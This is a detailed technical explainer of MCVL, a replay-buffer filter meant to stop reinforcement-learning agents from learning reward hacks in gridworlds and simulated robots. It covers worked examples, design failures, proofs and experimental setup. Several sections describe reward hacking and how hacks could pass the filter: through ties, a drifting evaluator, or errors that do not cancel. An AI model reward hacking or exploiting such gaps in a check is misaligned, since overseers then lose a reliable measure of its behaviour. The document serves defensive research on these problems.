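MCVL leaves the ordinary work of reinforcement learning to an off-policy learner, which chooses the actions and updates the value function as usual. The filter only decides which transitions enter the replay buffer. An agent can therefore still press the faulty cell in Box Moving by accident, but the filter should keep it from learning to do so again. Opryshko and colleagues built a version for gridworlds, MC-DDQN, and one for simulated robots, MC-TD3. In both, each step of training runs as follows:

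1. The learner takes an action and observes a transition.
2. If the reward is close to what a learned reward model predicts, the transition enters the buffer without a check.
3. Otherwise, MCVL copies the learner twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, one with the transition and one without it.
4. MCVL runs the two resulting policies from the same start states and scores them with the evaluator, a frozen copy of the agent's current reward model and value function.
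5. If the policy trained with the transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores lower, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment.
6. The live learner and its reward model train on a batch from the buffer, even after a rejection.

### Pretraining on seed data

The reward model $R_\psi(s,a)$ predicts the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is trained by regression on observed rewards, and the value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is trained in the usual way. Both start training on seed data that contains no hacking. Without such data, the reward model would learn the +5 reward in Box Moving like any other reward, and the evaluator could not distinguish progress from hacking.

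For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues pretrain the agent in a Safe version without the loophole, for 10,000 steps by default and 1,000 in Box Moving. For the robots, they use random actions in the full environment, because these rarely trigger the hack. In Reacher, for example, a simulated arm earns a faulty bonus only if its tip stays in a small region for 15 steps in a row. They suggest human demonstrations, filtered trajectories or simpler tasks as other sources of seed data.

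The seed data contains only proxy rewards, so it doesn't show where the intended reward differs from them. The evaluator cannot determine that pressing the faulty cell is wrong. It has only a prediction of the reward for pressing it, made before the agent encountered the fault.

### The trigger for a check

MCVL runs a check when the observed reward $r$ differs enough from the prediction:

$$|r - R_\psi(s,a)| \ge \delta_r.$$

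The threshold $\delta_r$ is 0.05 in the gridworlds and Reacher, where rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is 2.0 for the walking robots Ant and HalfCheetah, whose rewards are larger. A reward that is too low or too high can trigger a check. A missing penalty can too, as when an agent crosses the punishment cell in Absent Supervisor while no supervisor is present.

The trigger only saves computation, and a designer can set the threshold to zero to check every transition. With a positive threshold, a hack that changes the reward by no more than the threshold passes unchecked. A transition that sets up a hack without producing an unusual reward also passes unchecked. In Rocks and Diamonds, if pressing the switch brings no unexpected reward by itself, the filter has to catch the inflated rock rewards that follow.

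MCVL uses a surprising reward only as a trigger for a closer check of the transition. Discarding every such transition would take much less computation, but it would fail the No-Hack test.

### Forecasting with two copies of the learner

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the current replay buffer and $T$ the new transition. MCVL trains each copy of the learner for $l$ updates, which gives two forecasted policies:

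$$\tilde\pi^{0} = \mathrm{Forecast}(\mathcal{D},\, l), \qquad \tilde\pi^{+} = \mathrm{Forecast}(\mathcal{D}\cup\{T\},\, l).$$

The copies learn from the observed rewards, just as the live learner would, and their training leaves the live learner unchanged.

In MCVL, Opryshko and colleagues add the new transition to every batch used to train the second copy, so the copy trains on it 5,000 times. If batches of 32 were drawn at random from the default buffer of 10,000 transitions, any one transition would appear only about 16 times in 5,000 updates. Including the new transition in every batch makes the comparison less noisy, but it also makes $\tilde\pi^{+}$ closer to a prediction of what the agent would do after learning the transition thoroughly than a literal prediction of the next 5,000 updates. That seems the right test for a hack, since an agent that begins to collect a faulty reward will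 soon fill its buffer with similar transitions.

A comment in the pseudocode restricts this shortcut to deterministic environments, probably because in a random environment, repeating one lucky outcome in every batch would teach the copy that the outcome is common.

### Scoring with the frozen evaluator

MCVL next lets each forecasted policy act for $n$ steps from a start state. The evaluator scores the resulting trajectory $\tau$ by adding up predicted rewards and estimating what comes afterwards:

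$$\hat G_n(\tau) = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

A policy's score $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average of $\hat G_n$ over $k$ such rollouts, and MCVL admits the transition if

$$\hat J(\tilde\pi^{+}) \ge \hat J(\tilde\pi^{0}).$$

The filter can detect a hack because the rewards in the sum come from the reward model, not the environment. The copy that trained on a faulty reward will pursue it, but the reward model has not yet trained on that reward and gives the copy no credit for collecting it. The same evaluator also scores both policies, with its parameters fixed at the live agent's current values. If each copy supplied its own evaluator, the copy that had learned the hack would score itself by the objective it had just acquired, like the hedonistic chess agent.

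The last term of the formula is less reliable because $Q_\theta$ estimates the return if the live agent took over after step $n$, when in fact the forecasted policy would stay in control. A hacking policy can therefore get credit for useful work that it would never do. With a discount factor of 0.95, this term has a weight of about 0.21 (0.95³⁰) at the default 30 steps, compared with 0.77 at 5 steps.

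The rollouts need a model of how the world responds to actions. In most of their experiments, Opryshko and colleagues used the simulator itself, where a policy can carry out a hack without harm. A physical robot would need a learned model, because otherwise it would have to perform a hack before the filter could score it. For one experiment in Box Moving, they trained a small neural network on 50 episodes of random behaviour to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.

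### A hack in Box Moving

The scores in this example are invented. Scaling rewards to between −1 and 1 turns the faulty +5 into 1, and the ordinary rewards of +1 and −1 into 0.2 and −0.2. Suppose the agent has finished pretraining in the Safe version and now presses the bottom cell in the Full version for the first time.

1. The agent observes a reward of 1, but the reward model predicts −0.2. The difference of 1.2 is far above the threshold of 0.05, so MCVL runs a check.
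2. MCVL trains two copies of the learner for 500 updates each, the setting for Box Moving. The copy without the transition learns to alternate between two up-arrows. The copy with it learns to press the bottom cell on every second step.
3. Both policies run for 30 steps from the same start states. For simplicity, ignore the few steps each needs to get into position.
4. The discount factors over 30 steps sum to 15.7. The first policy has a predicted reward of 0.2 on every step, and suppose the value function estimates 3.5 for its final state. Its score is 15.7 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 3.5 ≈ 3.89.
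5. The hacking policy has a predicted reward of −0.2 on every step. Suppose the value function gives 2 for its final state, because the live agent would go back to moving the box up. Its score is 15.7 × (−0.2) + 0.21 × 2 ≈ −2.71.
6. Since −2.71 is below 3.89, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment. The live learner and the reward model then train on an ordinary batch from the buffer.

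If the filter had used the environment's own rewards instead of the predicted ones, the hacking policy would have scored about 6.95, and the hack would have entered the buffer.

### An unfamiliar reward that passes

Suppose the agent in the No-Hack version presses the top cell, which holds the harmless +5. It observes a scaled reward of 1 but predicted 0.2, so the difference of 0.8 also triggers a check.

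The copy trained with the transition learns a route that includes the top cell and still moves the box up. The evaluator has not yet learned the extra reward, so it predicts the ordinary 0.2 on every step, and the score is again 3.89. The other copy also scores 3.89, and MCVL admits the transition because the scores are tied. The reward model can now train on it. As the model's prediction for the top cell rises from 0.2 towards 1, later forecasts score higher for pressing the cell. Once the prediction is within 0.05 of the observed reward, MCVL stops checking that cell.

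The filter admitted this transition because the new behaviour did not lower the score under the evaluator's existing standard, regardless of the size of the new reward. Suppose the agent could press the top cell only by giving up the ordinary reward on every second step. The forecasted policy would then score about 1.61 + 0.75 = 2.36, and MCVL would reject the transition, although the observed return would more than double. The evaluator cannot distinguish a valuable discovery that requires giving up some familiar reward from a hack. This limits the filter's permissiveness, and the No-Hack version does not test that limit.

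### Why ties matter

The general algorithm of Opryshko and colleagues accepts ties, and so does the detailed pseudocode for MC-DDQN in the published version. In a copy of their preprint, the MC-DDQN pseudocode has a strict inequality, which would reject ties. This is probably a misprint, because the comment beside it describes a policy that is "not worse".

The choice has large effects because a DDQN policy changes only when one action's value overtakes another's. Many surprising but harmless transitions never cause this, so both copies end up with the same policy and exactly equal scores. A rule that rejected ties would reject such a transition every time it occurred. The reward model would never learn to predict its reward, so each recurrence would trigger another compute-intensive check and another reset.

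Because the filter accepts ties, it also accepts a hack that the forecast fails to learn. If both copies ignore the faulty cell, they score the same, regardless of how the cell would eventually affect the agent's behaviour. Several of MCVL's design choices prevent these false ties.

Exact ties should be much rarer in MC-TD3. Its policies output continuous values such as joint torques, so two copies trained on slightly different batches will almost always behave a little differently. The acceptance rule has no tolerance, so a tiny difference in score can cause the filter to reject a harmless transition. Some of these wrongful rejections seem unavoidable.

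### Failures that shaped the design

Opryshko and colleagues arrived at much of this design after simpler versions had let hacks through.

The first version of the filter trained one copy of the agent's current policy with the new transition and compared it with the current policy. The copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer. Suppose the current policy scores 2, a copy trained with a harmful transition scores 3, and a copy trained equally long without it scores 3.9. The filter would admit the transition if it compared 3 with 2, but reject it if it compared 3 with 3.9. Training two copies for the same number of updates, one with the transition and one without, separates the effect of the transition from that of extra training.

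Forecasting only one gradient step would take far less compute, but the policies before and after the update would usually score the same, even when the update reinforces a hack. Suppose an agent values moving up at 4 and moving down at 1, and one update on a hack raises the value of moving down to 1.01. The agent still moves up, so the two policies tie. After hundreds of such updates, the agent values moving down more than moving up, and its policy changes. By then the reward model and the value function have both learned the faulty reward, so the evaluator scores the hack highly. A long forecast reveals the change in behaviour before the live networks have learned the faulty reward. To choose the forecast's length, Opryshko and colleagues suggest adding an artificial transition that changes the best policy, then counting how many updates the learner needs to adopt the new behaviour.

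Short rollouts caused a different error. An agent may have to cross several low-reward states before it reaches a good one, while a hacking agent can stay where it is. Suppose a useful policy has a predicted reward of −0.1 for six steps and 0.2 on every step after that, while a hacking policy's predicted reward is always 0. Leaving aside the value function's term, the useful policy's discounted score is −0.45 over 5 steps, which is below the hacking policy's score of 0. Over 30 steps it is about 1.55, which is above it. An accurate value function would account for the later rewards that a short rollout misses, but the filter's value function has never been trained on the forecasted policies. For fixed-length tasks with a simulator, Opryshko and colleagues recommend rollouts as long as the whole episode. With a learned world model, prediction errors build up and limit how long a rollout can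 usefully be.

Where the rollouts start matters because some actions are irreversible. In Rocks and Diamonds, an agent that has pushed a rock into the goal area cannot get it out. When Opryshko and colleagues scored both policies from the agent's current state, all the rollouts began with the rock already there, and the comparison came out the same every time. In rollouts from the start of an episode, only one policy pushes the rock in. If a reset is impossible, the agent could store earlier start states and begin its rollouts from those.

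Chance can also distort the comparison. In Tomato Watering, the tomatoes dry out at random, so one policy might score higher only because fewer tomatoes dried out. Opryshko and colleagues therefore give both policies the same start states and random seeds, and use the same seeds to draw the training batches for both copies. In Tomato Watering, they also raise the number of rollouts from 20 to 100, which reduces the random error in the average by a factor of about 2.2.

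The reset after a rejection deals with hacks that continue over several steps. Suppose the agent pushes a rock into the goal area after pressing the switch, and MCVL rejects the transition. On the next step the rock is still there, so the agent receives another inflated reward. If the buffer contains no transition leading into the state with the rock, the second copy cannot pass the value of the new reward back to earlier states and never learns a path to that reward from the start. It then behaves like the first copy, the scores tie, and MCVL accepts the new transition. A reset ends the episode before this can happen. Opryshko and colleagues mention turning off learning for the rest of the episode as an alternative, and expect that in practice an operator would return the agent to a safe state after a suspected hack.

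Keeping rejected transitions and replacing their rewards with a large penalty would undermine the filter's check. The penalised transitions would build up in the buffer, and both copies would learn from them to avoid the hack. The forecast would then no longer show the effect of a new hacking transition.

### How the two versions differ

DDQN handles environments with a small number of possible actions. The live agent usually takes the highest-value action but sometimes takes a random one, while the forecasted policies always take the highest-value action.

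MC-TD3 uses Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which handles continuous actions. TD3 has an actor network that outputs an action directly and two value functions, called critics, that estimate the value of the actor's actions. For each forecast, MC-TD3 copies the actor and the critics, trains the copies with ordinary TD3 updates and runs the resulting actors in the rollouts. The trigger, the evaluator's formula and the acceptance rule are the same as in MC-DDQN.

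### What one check costs

Each check trains two copies for $l$ updates each and runs $k$ rollouts of $n$ steps for each of two policies. The default gridworld settings are $l$ = 5,000, $k$ = 20 and $n$ = 30, so each check takes 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 learner updates and 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200 rollout steps. The other environments use different settings.

| Environment | Updates per copy | Rollouts per policy | Steps per rollout | Learner updates per check | Rollout steps per check |
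|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 500 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Absent Supervisor | 5,000 | 20 | 30 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Tomato Watering | 5,000 | 100 | 30 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 7,500 | 20 | 30 | 15,000 | 1,200 |
| Reacher | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Ant and HalfCheetah | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the copies also collect fresh experience from the transition model during the forecast, which made detection more reliable.

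An unchecked step takes one learner update. The default training run in the Full version of a gridworld lasts 10,000 steps, so one check takes 10,000 updates, as many as the whole run would without the filter. The run would need 100 million extra updates if every step triggered a check, and a million if one step in a hundred did. Each update takes little compute because the networks have only two hidden layers of 128 units. But MCVL is practical only if surprising rewards are rare, which depends on how well the reward model has learned the ordinary ones.

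### How one admitted hack can corrupt the evaluator

The evaluator is frozen only during a check. Between checks, the live reward model and value function keep training on the buffer, and the next check uses their latest versions. The filter needs this training to recognise legitimate new rewards, such as the +5 in No-Hack, but the two models also learn from any hack that enters the buffer.

In the Box Moving example, the hacking policy presses the faulty cell on every second step. The table shows this policy's score as the reward model's prediction for that cell rises from −0.2 towards the observed reward of 1. Everything else stays the same, and the policy that moves the box up still scores 3.89.

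| Predicted reward for the faulty cell | Score of the hacking policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −2.71 | Rejected |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | Rejected |
| 0.8 | 5.34 | Accepted |
| 0.98 | 6.79 | No check |

The hack begins to pass when the prediction reaches about 0.62, and sooner if the value function has also learned from it. Above 0.95, the prediction is so close to the observed reward that the trigger stops firing, and further hacking transitions enter the buffer unchecked.

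The filter measures only what a new transition adds to the experience already in the buffer, so a hacking transition that enters the buffer can weaken the filter even if the evaluator remains accurate. The baseline copy trains on the buffer, so it may now learn the hack too. Both forecasted policies would then press the faulty cell and score equally badly, and MCVL would accept the next hacking transition as a tie.

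Wrongly admitting one transition need not lead to collapse. With the default buffer, a single transition appears in only about one live batch in 300, and the reward model may barely change in response. In Box Moving, which has a buffer of 1,000, it would appear in about one batch in 30. The reward model in the gridworlds also has a learning rate 100 times that of the value function, so it probably learns a faulty reward much faster. Each hack admitted makes the next more likely to be admitted. Conversely, Opryshko and colleagues point out that a buffer free of hacks helps keep the evaluator accurate.

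The seed data may not protect the evaluator for long. In most of the gridworlds, the buffer is no larger than the number of training steps in the Full version. If it drops its oldest entries first, as replay buffers usually do, new transitions will have replaced nearly all the seed data by the end of training. Hacking transitions admitted early could stay in the buffer until then, because MCVL never re-examines transitions it has admitted. A designer who discovered the hack would have to remove those transitions and retrain both the learner and the evaluator from clean data.

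## What the filter's guarantees establish

Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL rejects any sufficiently harmful transition and admits any sufficiently beneficial one, provided its evaluator predicts the intended return accurately. The proof takes a few lines, but the condition is much harder to meet, because the predictions must also be accurate for hacking policies that the evaluator has never learned about.

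### Three results from one assumption

As before, $\tilde\pi^{+}$ is the policy forecasted with the new transition and $\tilde\pi^{0}$ the one forecasted without it. Assumption 3.1 says that the evaluator's score $\hat J$ is within some error $\epsilon$ of the intended return for every policy in a set that includes both forecasts:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi)| \le \epsilon.$$

Let $\Delta = J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^{+}) - J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^{0})$ be the true effect of including the transition, and $\hat\Delta = \hat J(\tilde\pi^{+}) - \hat J(\tilde\pi^{0})$ the effect that the evaluator predicts. Each score is off by at most $\epsilon$, so the two differences are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. MCVL admits the transition when $\hat\Delta \ge 0$, and the three parts of Proposition 3.2 follow:

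1. Safety: if $\Delta < -2\epsilon$, then $\hat\Delta \le \Delta + 2\epsilon < 0$, so MCVL rejects the transition.
2. Permissiveness: if MCVL rejects the transition, then $\hat\Delta < 0$, so $\Delta < 2\epsilon$. It therefore never rejects a transition that would raise the intended return by more than $2\epsilon$.
3. Bounded degradation: if MCVL admits the transition, then $\hat\Delta \ge 0$, so $\Delta \ge -2\epsilon$.

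The first and third parts are logically the same statement. For effects between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, the filter may decide either way.

The proposition bounds degradation relative to the forecast for training without the new transition, not relative to the agent's current policy. Suppose the agent's intended return is 4, further training on the existing buffer would lower it to 3, and training with the new transition would lower it to 1.5. With $\epsilon$ = 1, MCVL may admit the transition, since 1.5 is within 2 of 3. The agent's intended return could then fall by 2.5 without contradicting the proposition.

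### Reward error and value error

Lemma A.1 splits $\epsilon$ into two sources. It assumes that the rollouts use the environment's true dynamics and that there are enough of them to remove random error. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the reward model's largest error over all state-action pairs, and $\epsilon_Q$ the value function's. Then for rollouts of $n$ steps,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi)| \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q.$$

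The first term adds up the discounted reward errors during the rollout, and the second is the discounted error in the estimate of what comes afterwards. At the default settings for gridworlds, with a discount factor of 0.95 and 30 steps, the multipliers are 15.7 and 0.21. Errors of 0.05 and 1 give

$$\epsilon = 15.7 \times 0.05 + 0.21 \times 1 \approx 1.0,$$

so MCVL is certain to catch only harms above about 2.0. That is a lot in Box Moving, where an agent that earns the ordinary scaled reward of 0.2 on every step has a total return of 4. An admitted transition could cost half of it, and the filter could reject one that raised the return from 2.5 to 4.

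Rearranging the bound shows when longer rollouts help:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(\epsilon_Q - \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The bound shrinks with $n$ only if $\epsilon_Q$ exceeds $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward error of 0.05, this threshold is exactly 1, which is the value error in the example above, so the length of the rollouts doesn't affect the bound there. The table gives $\epsilon$ for the same reward error and other value errors.

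| Value error $\epsilon_Q$ | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.86 | 1.02 |

Opryshko and colleagues expect the value error to be above break-even in practice, which favours long rollouts. But longer rollouts cannot bring the bound below $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, which rises as the discount factor approaches one. For the walking robots Ant and HalfCheetah, they use a discount factor of 0.99 and rollouts of 1,000 steps, so $\epsilon$ is about 100 times the reward error. If the reward model's largest error were 2, the discrepancy at which the trigger starts to fire, the filter would be guaranteed to catch only losses above 400. For comparison, a robot that earned 4 on every step would have a discounted return of about 400.

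These figures are worst cases. The proof replaces every reward error along a rollout with the largest one anywhere, but the error in a policy's score depends only on the states it visits and the actions it takes there. A bad prediction for a cell that neither forecast enters does no harm. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on how well the evaluator predicts rewards for the states and actions that a hacking policy reaches.

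### Accuracy on hacking policies

The seed data contains no hacking transitions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reviews the theory of learning from stored data, where guarantees for estimating a policy's return require the data to cover the states and actions that the policy visits. MCVL can simulate where a hacking policy would go, but the reward model must extrapolate to predict what the policy would earn there.

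Adding hacking transitions to the data would not help, because they carry the proxy reward. In Box Moving, a reward model that learned the faulty cell's proxy reward perfectly would predict a scaled reward of 1 there. If the intended reward for that cell is −0.2, the error is 1.2, and the lemma's bound exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies' intended returns. The evaluator therefore has either no data on the hack or data with the wrong reward. Opryshko and colleagues argue that pretraining on hack-free data reduces both errors and that successful filtering keeps them small. This is plausible for ordinary behaviour, but neither step provides information about a hack's intended reward. They concede that a small $\epsilon$ "is not guaranteed in general".

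A designer needs only labels for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour to use Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound, but checking Assumption 3.1 in the same way would require samples of hacks that the agent has not yet found.

Safety alone requires less than the full assumption, since it fails only if the evaluator rates the hack too high or the alternative too low. Suppose the evaluator's estimate is within 0.3 of the true value for the familiar policy, but may be up to 0.2 too high or 5 too low for the unfamiliar one. The filter rejects every harm above 0.5, but it may also reject a benefit of up to 5.3. An evaluator that is pessimistic about unfamiliar states therefore makes the filter safer but less permissive. However, nothing in MCVL's training makes the reward model pessimistic, so its estimates for unfamiliar states could be wrong in either direction.

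The value function adds its own error because it estimates the live agent's return rather than the hacking policy's. In the earlier Box Moving example, it gave 2 for the hacking policy's final state. If the intended reward is −0.2 for every step of the hack, that state is worth −4 under the hacking policy. The error of 6, multiplied by 0.21, raises the hack's score from −4 to −2.71.

The filter still rejects the hack easily, because the other policy scores 3.89 and the true difference is 8. With rollouts of 5 steps, the same error would have added 4.6 to the hack's score. Long rollouts make the value function's mismatch tolerable, as long as the reward model is accurate for the cells the hack uses.

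### When shared errors cancel

Opryshko and colleagues reply that the effective threshold is probably tighter than $2\epsilon$. The two forecasts share an evaluator, start states and a transition model, so their errors should be positively correlated and "largely cancel" in the comparison. In the summary at the front of the published paper, they claim only that the errors partially cancel. They also point out that the filter needs the right ranking, not accurate scores.

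The point about ranking is correct, since an error that is the same for every policy changes no decision. But assuming that the evaluator ranks hacking policies below the alternatives means assuming that the filter works, so that assumption cannot serve as a guarantee.

Whether errors cancel depends on where the two policies spend their time. With rollouts long enough to ignore the value function, the error in the predicted difference is

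$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_{\tilde\pi^{+}}(s,a) - \mu_{\tilde\pi^{0}}(s,a)\big)\big(R_\psi(s,a) - R^*(s,a)\big).$$

An error in judging a pair cancels out of the comparison if both policies visit that pair equally often, but counts in full if only one of them visits it. Sharing start states and random seeds does not change this, because the policies choose different actions and so reach different states.

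In an invented example, an agent receives 0.2 per step on its usual route, where the proxy and intended rewards agree. A side room gives a proxy reward of 1 per step but an intended reward of 0. The seed data contains no visits to the room, so the reward is surprising when the agent first enters, and this triggers a check. The copy trained with the transition learns to stay in the room, while the copy trained without it keeps to the usual route. Their intended returns are 0 and 4, respectively, ignoring the few steps needed to reach the room.

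In each row of the table, the reward model's largest error is 0.3, so the lemma gives the same $\epsilon$ of 6.

| Where the reward model is wrong | Score of the usual route | Score of the side room | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 too high everywhere | 10 | 6 | Rejected |
| 0.3 too high in the side room only | 4 | 6 | Admitted |
| 0.3 too high in the side room, 0.3 too low on the usual route | −2 | 6 | Admitted |

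In the first row, the errors cancel completely and the filter decides correctly. In the second, only one branch visits the misjudged room, so nothing cancels, and MCVL admits a transition that makes the agent lose its entire intended return. In the third, the errors add up to 12, the full $2\epsilon$. Reward model errors can also block an improvement. If the room's intended reward were 0.4 and the reward model predicted 0.1, the room would score 2 against the alternative's 4, and the filter would reject a change that doubled the intended return from 4 to 8.

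The second row is a realistic pattern for reward hacking, since hacks often lead to situations that ordinary behaviour does not reach. Cancellation works best for small changes to familiar behaviour, where a mistake would also do less harm.

Longer forecasts do not remove this problem. Opryshko and colleagues show that the random noise in the comparison does not grow with the number of forecast updates. If each rollout's score has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$, the difference between two averages over $k$ paired rollouts has a variance of at most $2\sigma^2/k$. The gap between the two policies' scores generally grows with more updates, which makes a hack easier to detect. But as the policies diverge, they share fewer states, so fewer of the evaluator's errors cancel. More rollouts reduce the noise but not these systematic errors.

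### Loss over a whole training run

Proposition 3.2 covers one transition and two forecasts, but a training run may involve many checks. How the losses add up depends on whether the standard of comparison stays fixed.

Suppose the evaluator never changed and the agent replaced its policy only with one that scored at least as high. The score could then never fall. If the evaluator's score were within $\epsilon$ of the intended return for both the first and last policies, the last policy's intended return would be at most $2\epsilon$ below the first's, regardless of how many changes came between them.

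*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a similar result for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that perfectly maximises a fixed utility function whose error is at most $\epsilon_u$ per step falls at most $2\epsilon_u/(1-\gamma)$ short of the best possible return, and this loss does not increase over time. With an error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is again at most 2.0.

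MCVL doesn't meet these conditions. The evaluator keeps training between checks, and its errors can change direction. MCVL discards both forecasted copies, so the live agent doesn't become either of the policies that the proposition compares. It also admits transitions below the trigger threshold without checking them. If each check could lower the agent's return by $2\epsilon$ = 2, two checks could reduce a return of 4 to zero. Multiplying $2\epsilon$ by the number of admitted transitions doesn't give a proven limit on the total loss either, because the live agent's training doesn't follow the forecasts.

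Medical regulators face a version of this problem, known as bio-creep, when they approve a series of treatments that are each slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it for diagnostic software. One of the paper's rules compares each update with the latest approved version and allows a small loss on one measure if another improves. If the allowed loss is one percentage point, ten updates could take ten points off the share of sick patients that the software detects. A second rule compares every update with the original version, which limits the total loss to one point but lets later updates undo earlier gains.

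In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under rules without guaranteed error rates. MCVL resembles the first rule because it uses its latest evaluator to compare each change with what the agent would otherwise become. It does not deliberately allow for loss, but errors in the evaluator have the same effect as such an allowance.

Imperfect optimisation can make the accumulated loss worse. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent with a correct utility function that initially falls at most $\epsilon_o$ short of the best discounted return. If the agent can modify itself, its expected shortfall at step $t$ may grow to $\epsilon_o/\gamma^{t-1}$, up to the maximum possible return. With an initial shortfall of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and utilities between 0 and 1, the shortfall at step 100 could be about 16 out of a possible 20. Discounted back to the first step, that is only 0.1,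 so a nearly optimal agent might accept a modification that causes it.

This is a worst case for agents with unlimited power to modify themselves, and MCVL's updates are much more restricted. But MCVL also scores discounted return from the start of an episode, so a change that ruins behaviour only after step 100 would barely affect the comparison.

A guarantee for a whole run is possible under stricter conditions. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. It shows that, with high probability, all accepted changes improve utility if the utility function is fixed, the system installs exactly the candidate it tested, and the error probabilities of all the tests sum to no more than a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, one schedule allows an error probability of 2.5% in the first test, 0.83% in the second and 0.045% in the tenth,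 so later changes need stronger evidence.

Even with a fixed evaluator and a strict error budget, MCVL could not establish that a policy has a higher intended return. The statistical tests require samples of the utility that the designer cares about, but MCVL's rollouts sample only predicted rewards. The tests could therefore confirm only that a policy scores higher under the evaluator.

MCVL could instead admit a transition only if its predicted benefit exceeds a margin of $2\epsilon$. Under Assumption 3.1, training with an admitted transition would then always lead to a better policy than training without it. But the filter could reject transitions with benefits of up to $4\epsilon$, and it would reject every tie. The harmless +5 in the No-Hack version of Box Moving enters the buffer through a tie, so a filter with this margin would fail the No-Hack test.

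Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the same trade-off for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their rule adopts a change only if the measured gain on failed tasks exceeds the evaluation error plus the largest loss it allows on other tasks. With high probability, the gains guaranteed for each adopted change then add up over the run. But the rule stops approving improvements once the agent's average reward is high enough. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a failure rate of 5%, an allowed loss of 0.05 on the other tasks and a total evaluation error of 0.03, it approves nothing once the average reward reaches 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.03 ≈ 0.92.

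Cai and colleagues can exceed this ceiling by measuring each candidate's own losses instead of assuming the largest loss allowed. They can measure these losses because they score tasks with the reward they want to improve, whereas an agent protected by MCVL never observes the intended reward.

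## How the filter performed in experiments

Nobody can check MCVL's guarantee in advance, because it depends on how accurately the evaluator scores hacks that the agent has not yet found. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments. Opryshko and colleagues tested it on seven simulated tasks, four in gridworlds and three with robots. The filtered agents avoided the hacks that unfiltered agents learned and did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. But a much simpler method did equally well in five of the seven tasks.

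### The seven tasks

| Task | Hack | Intended measure | Seed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Pressing the faulty +5 cell | Moving the box up | 1,000 steps without the faulty cell |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing the punishment cell while no supervisor is present | Reaching the goal, with a penalty for the cell whether or not anyone is watching | 10,000 steps with the supervisor always present |
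| Tomato Watering | Using the bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Tomatoes that really have water | 10,000 steps without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Pressing the switch and collecting rocks | Collecting diamonds and avoiding rocks | 15,000 steps without the switch |
| Reacher | Holding the arm's tip in a small region for 15 steps | Reaching a target with little effort | 30,000 random steps |
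| Ant | Striking the ground hard while moving fast | Walking forward steadily | 100,000 random steps |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground | Running forward with little effort | 100,000 random steps |

Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of test environments. In the Full version of Absent Supervisor, the supervisor is present with probability 0.5, and the punishment cell carries an observed penalty only when the supervisor is there.

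For the three robot experiments, Opryshko and colleagues added faults to standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, the target moves between episodes but the faulty region stays fixed. A learner usually discovers the one-time bonus of 50 when the target happens to lie inside that region, because doing the task properly then also triggers the fault.

The other two faults imitate broken sensors. In Ant, if the total contact force exceeds 400 while the robot moves forward faster than 3.5, the agent receives a bonus of ten times the force. This simulates an accelerometer that overloads under a heavy gait and overstates the robot's speed. The HalfCheetah fault simulates a downward-facing speed sensor that gets too close to the ground. When the front tip drops below a height of −0.23 while the speed exceeds 6, the agent receives 1 for every millimetre the tip is below zero.

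These bonuses are so large that the reward check easily detects them. A single step that triggers the fault in Ant earns at least 4,000, roughly what a well-trained agent earns in a whole 1,000-step episode. In HalfCheetah, such a step earns at least 230, when the speed itself is worth about 6. The robot experiments don't show how well the filter would work against a fault that adds only a little reward at a time.

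### Four agents and ten seeds

Opryshko and colleagues compared four agents on each task: the base learner alone (DDQN in the gridworlds, TD3 for the robots), the same learner with the MCVL filter, the Oracle, and Frozen. All four used the same settings, pretrained networks and initial replay buffer.

They ran every agent with ten random seeds and recorded its proxy return and its true performance, which is the return on the intended measure. Their plots show the mean over the seeds with a 95% bootstrapped confidence interval. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws ten results from the original ten, allowing repeats, and computes the mean of each set. This shows how much the mean depends on which seeds were used.

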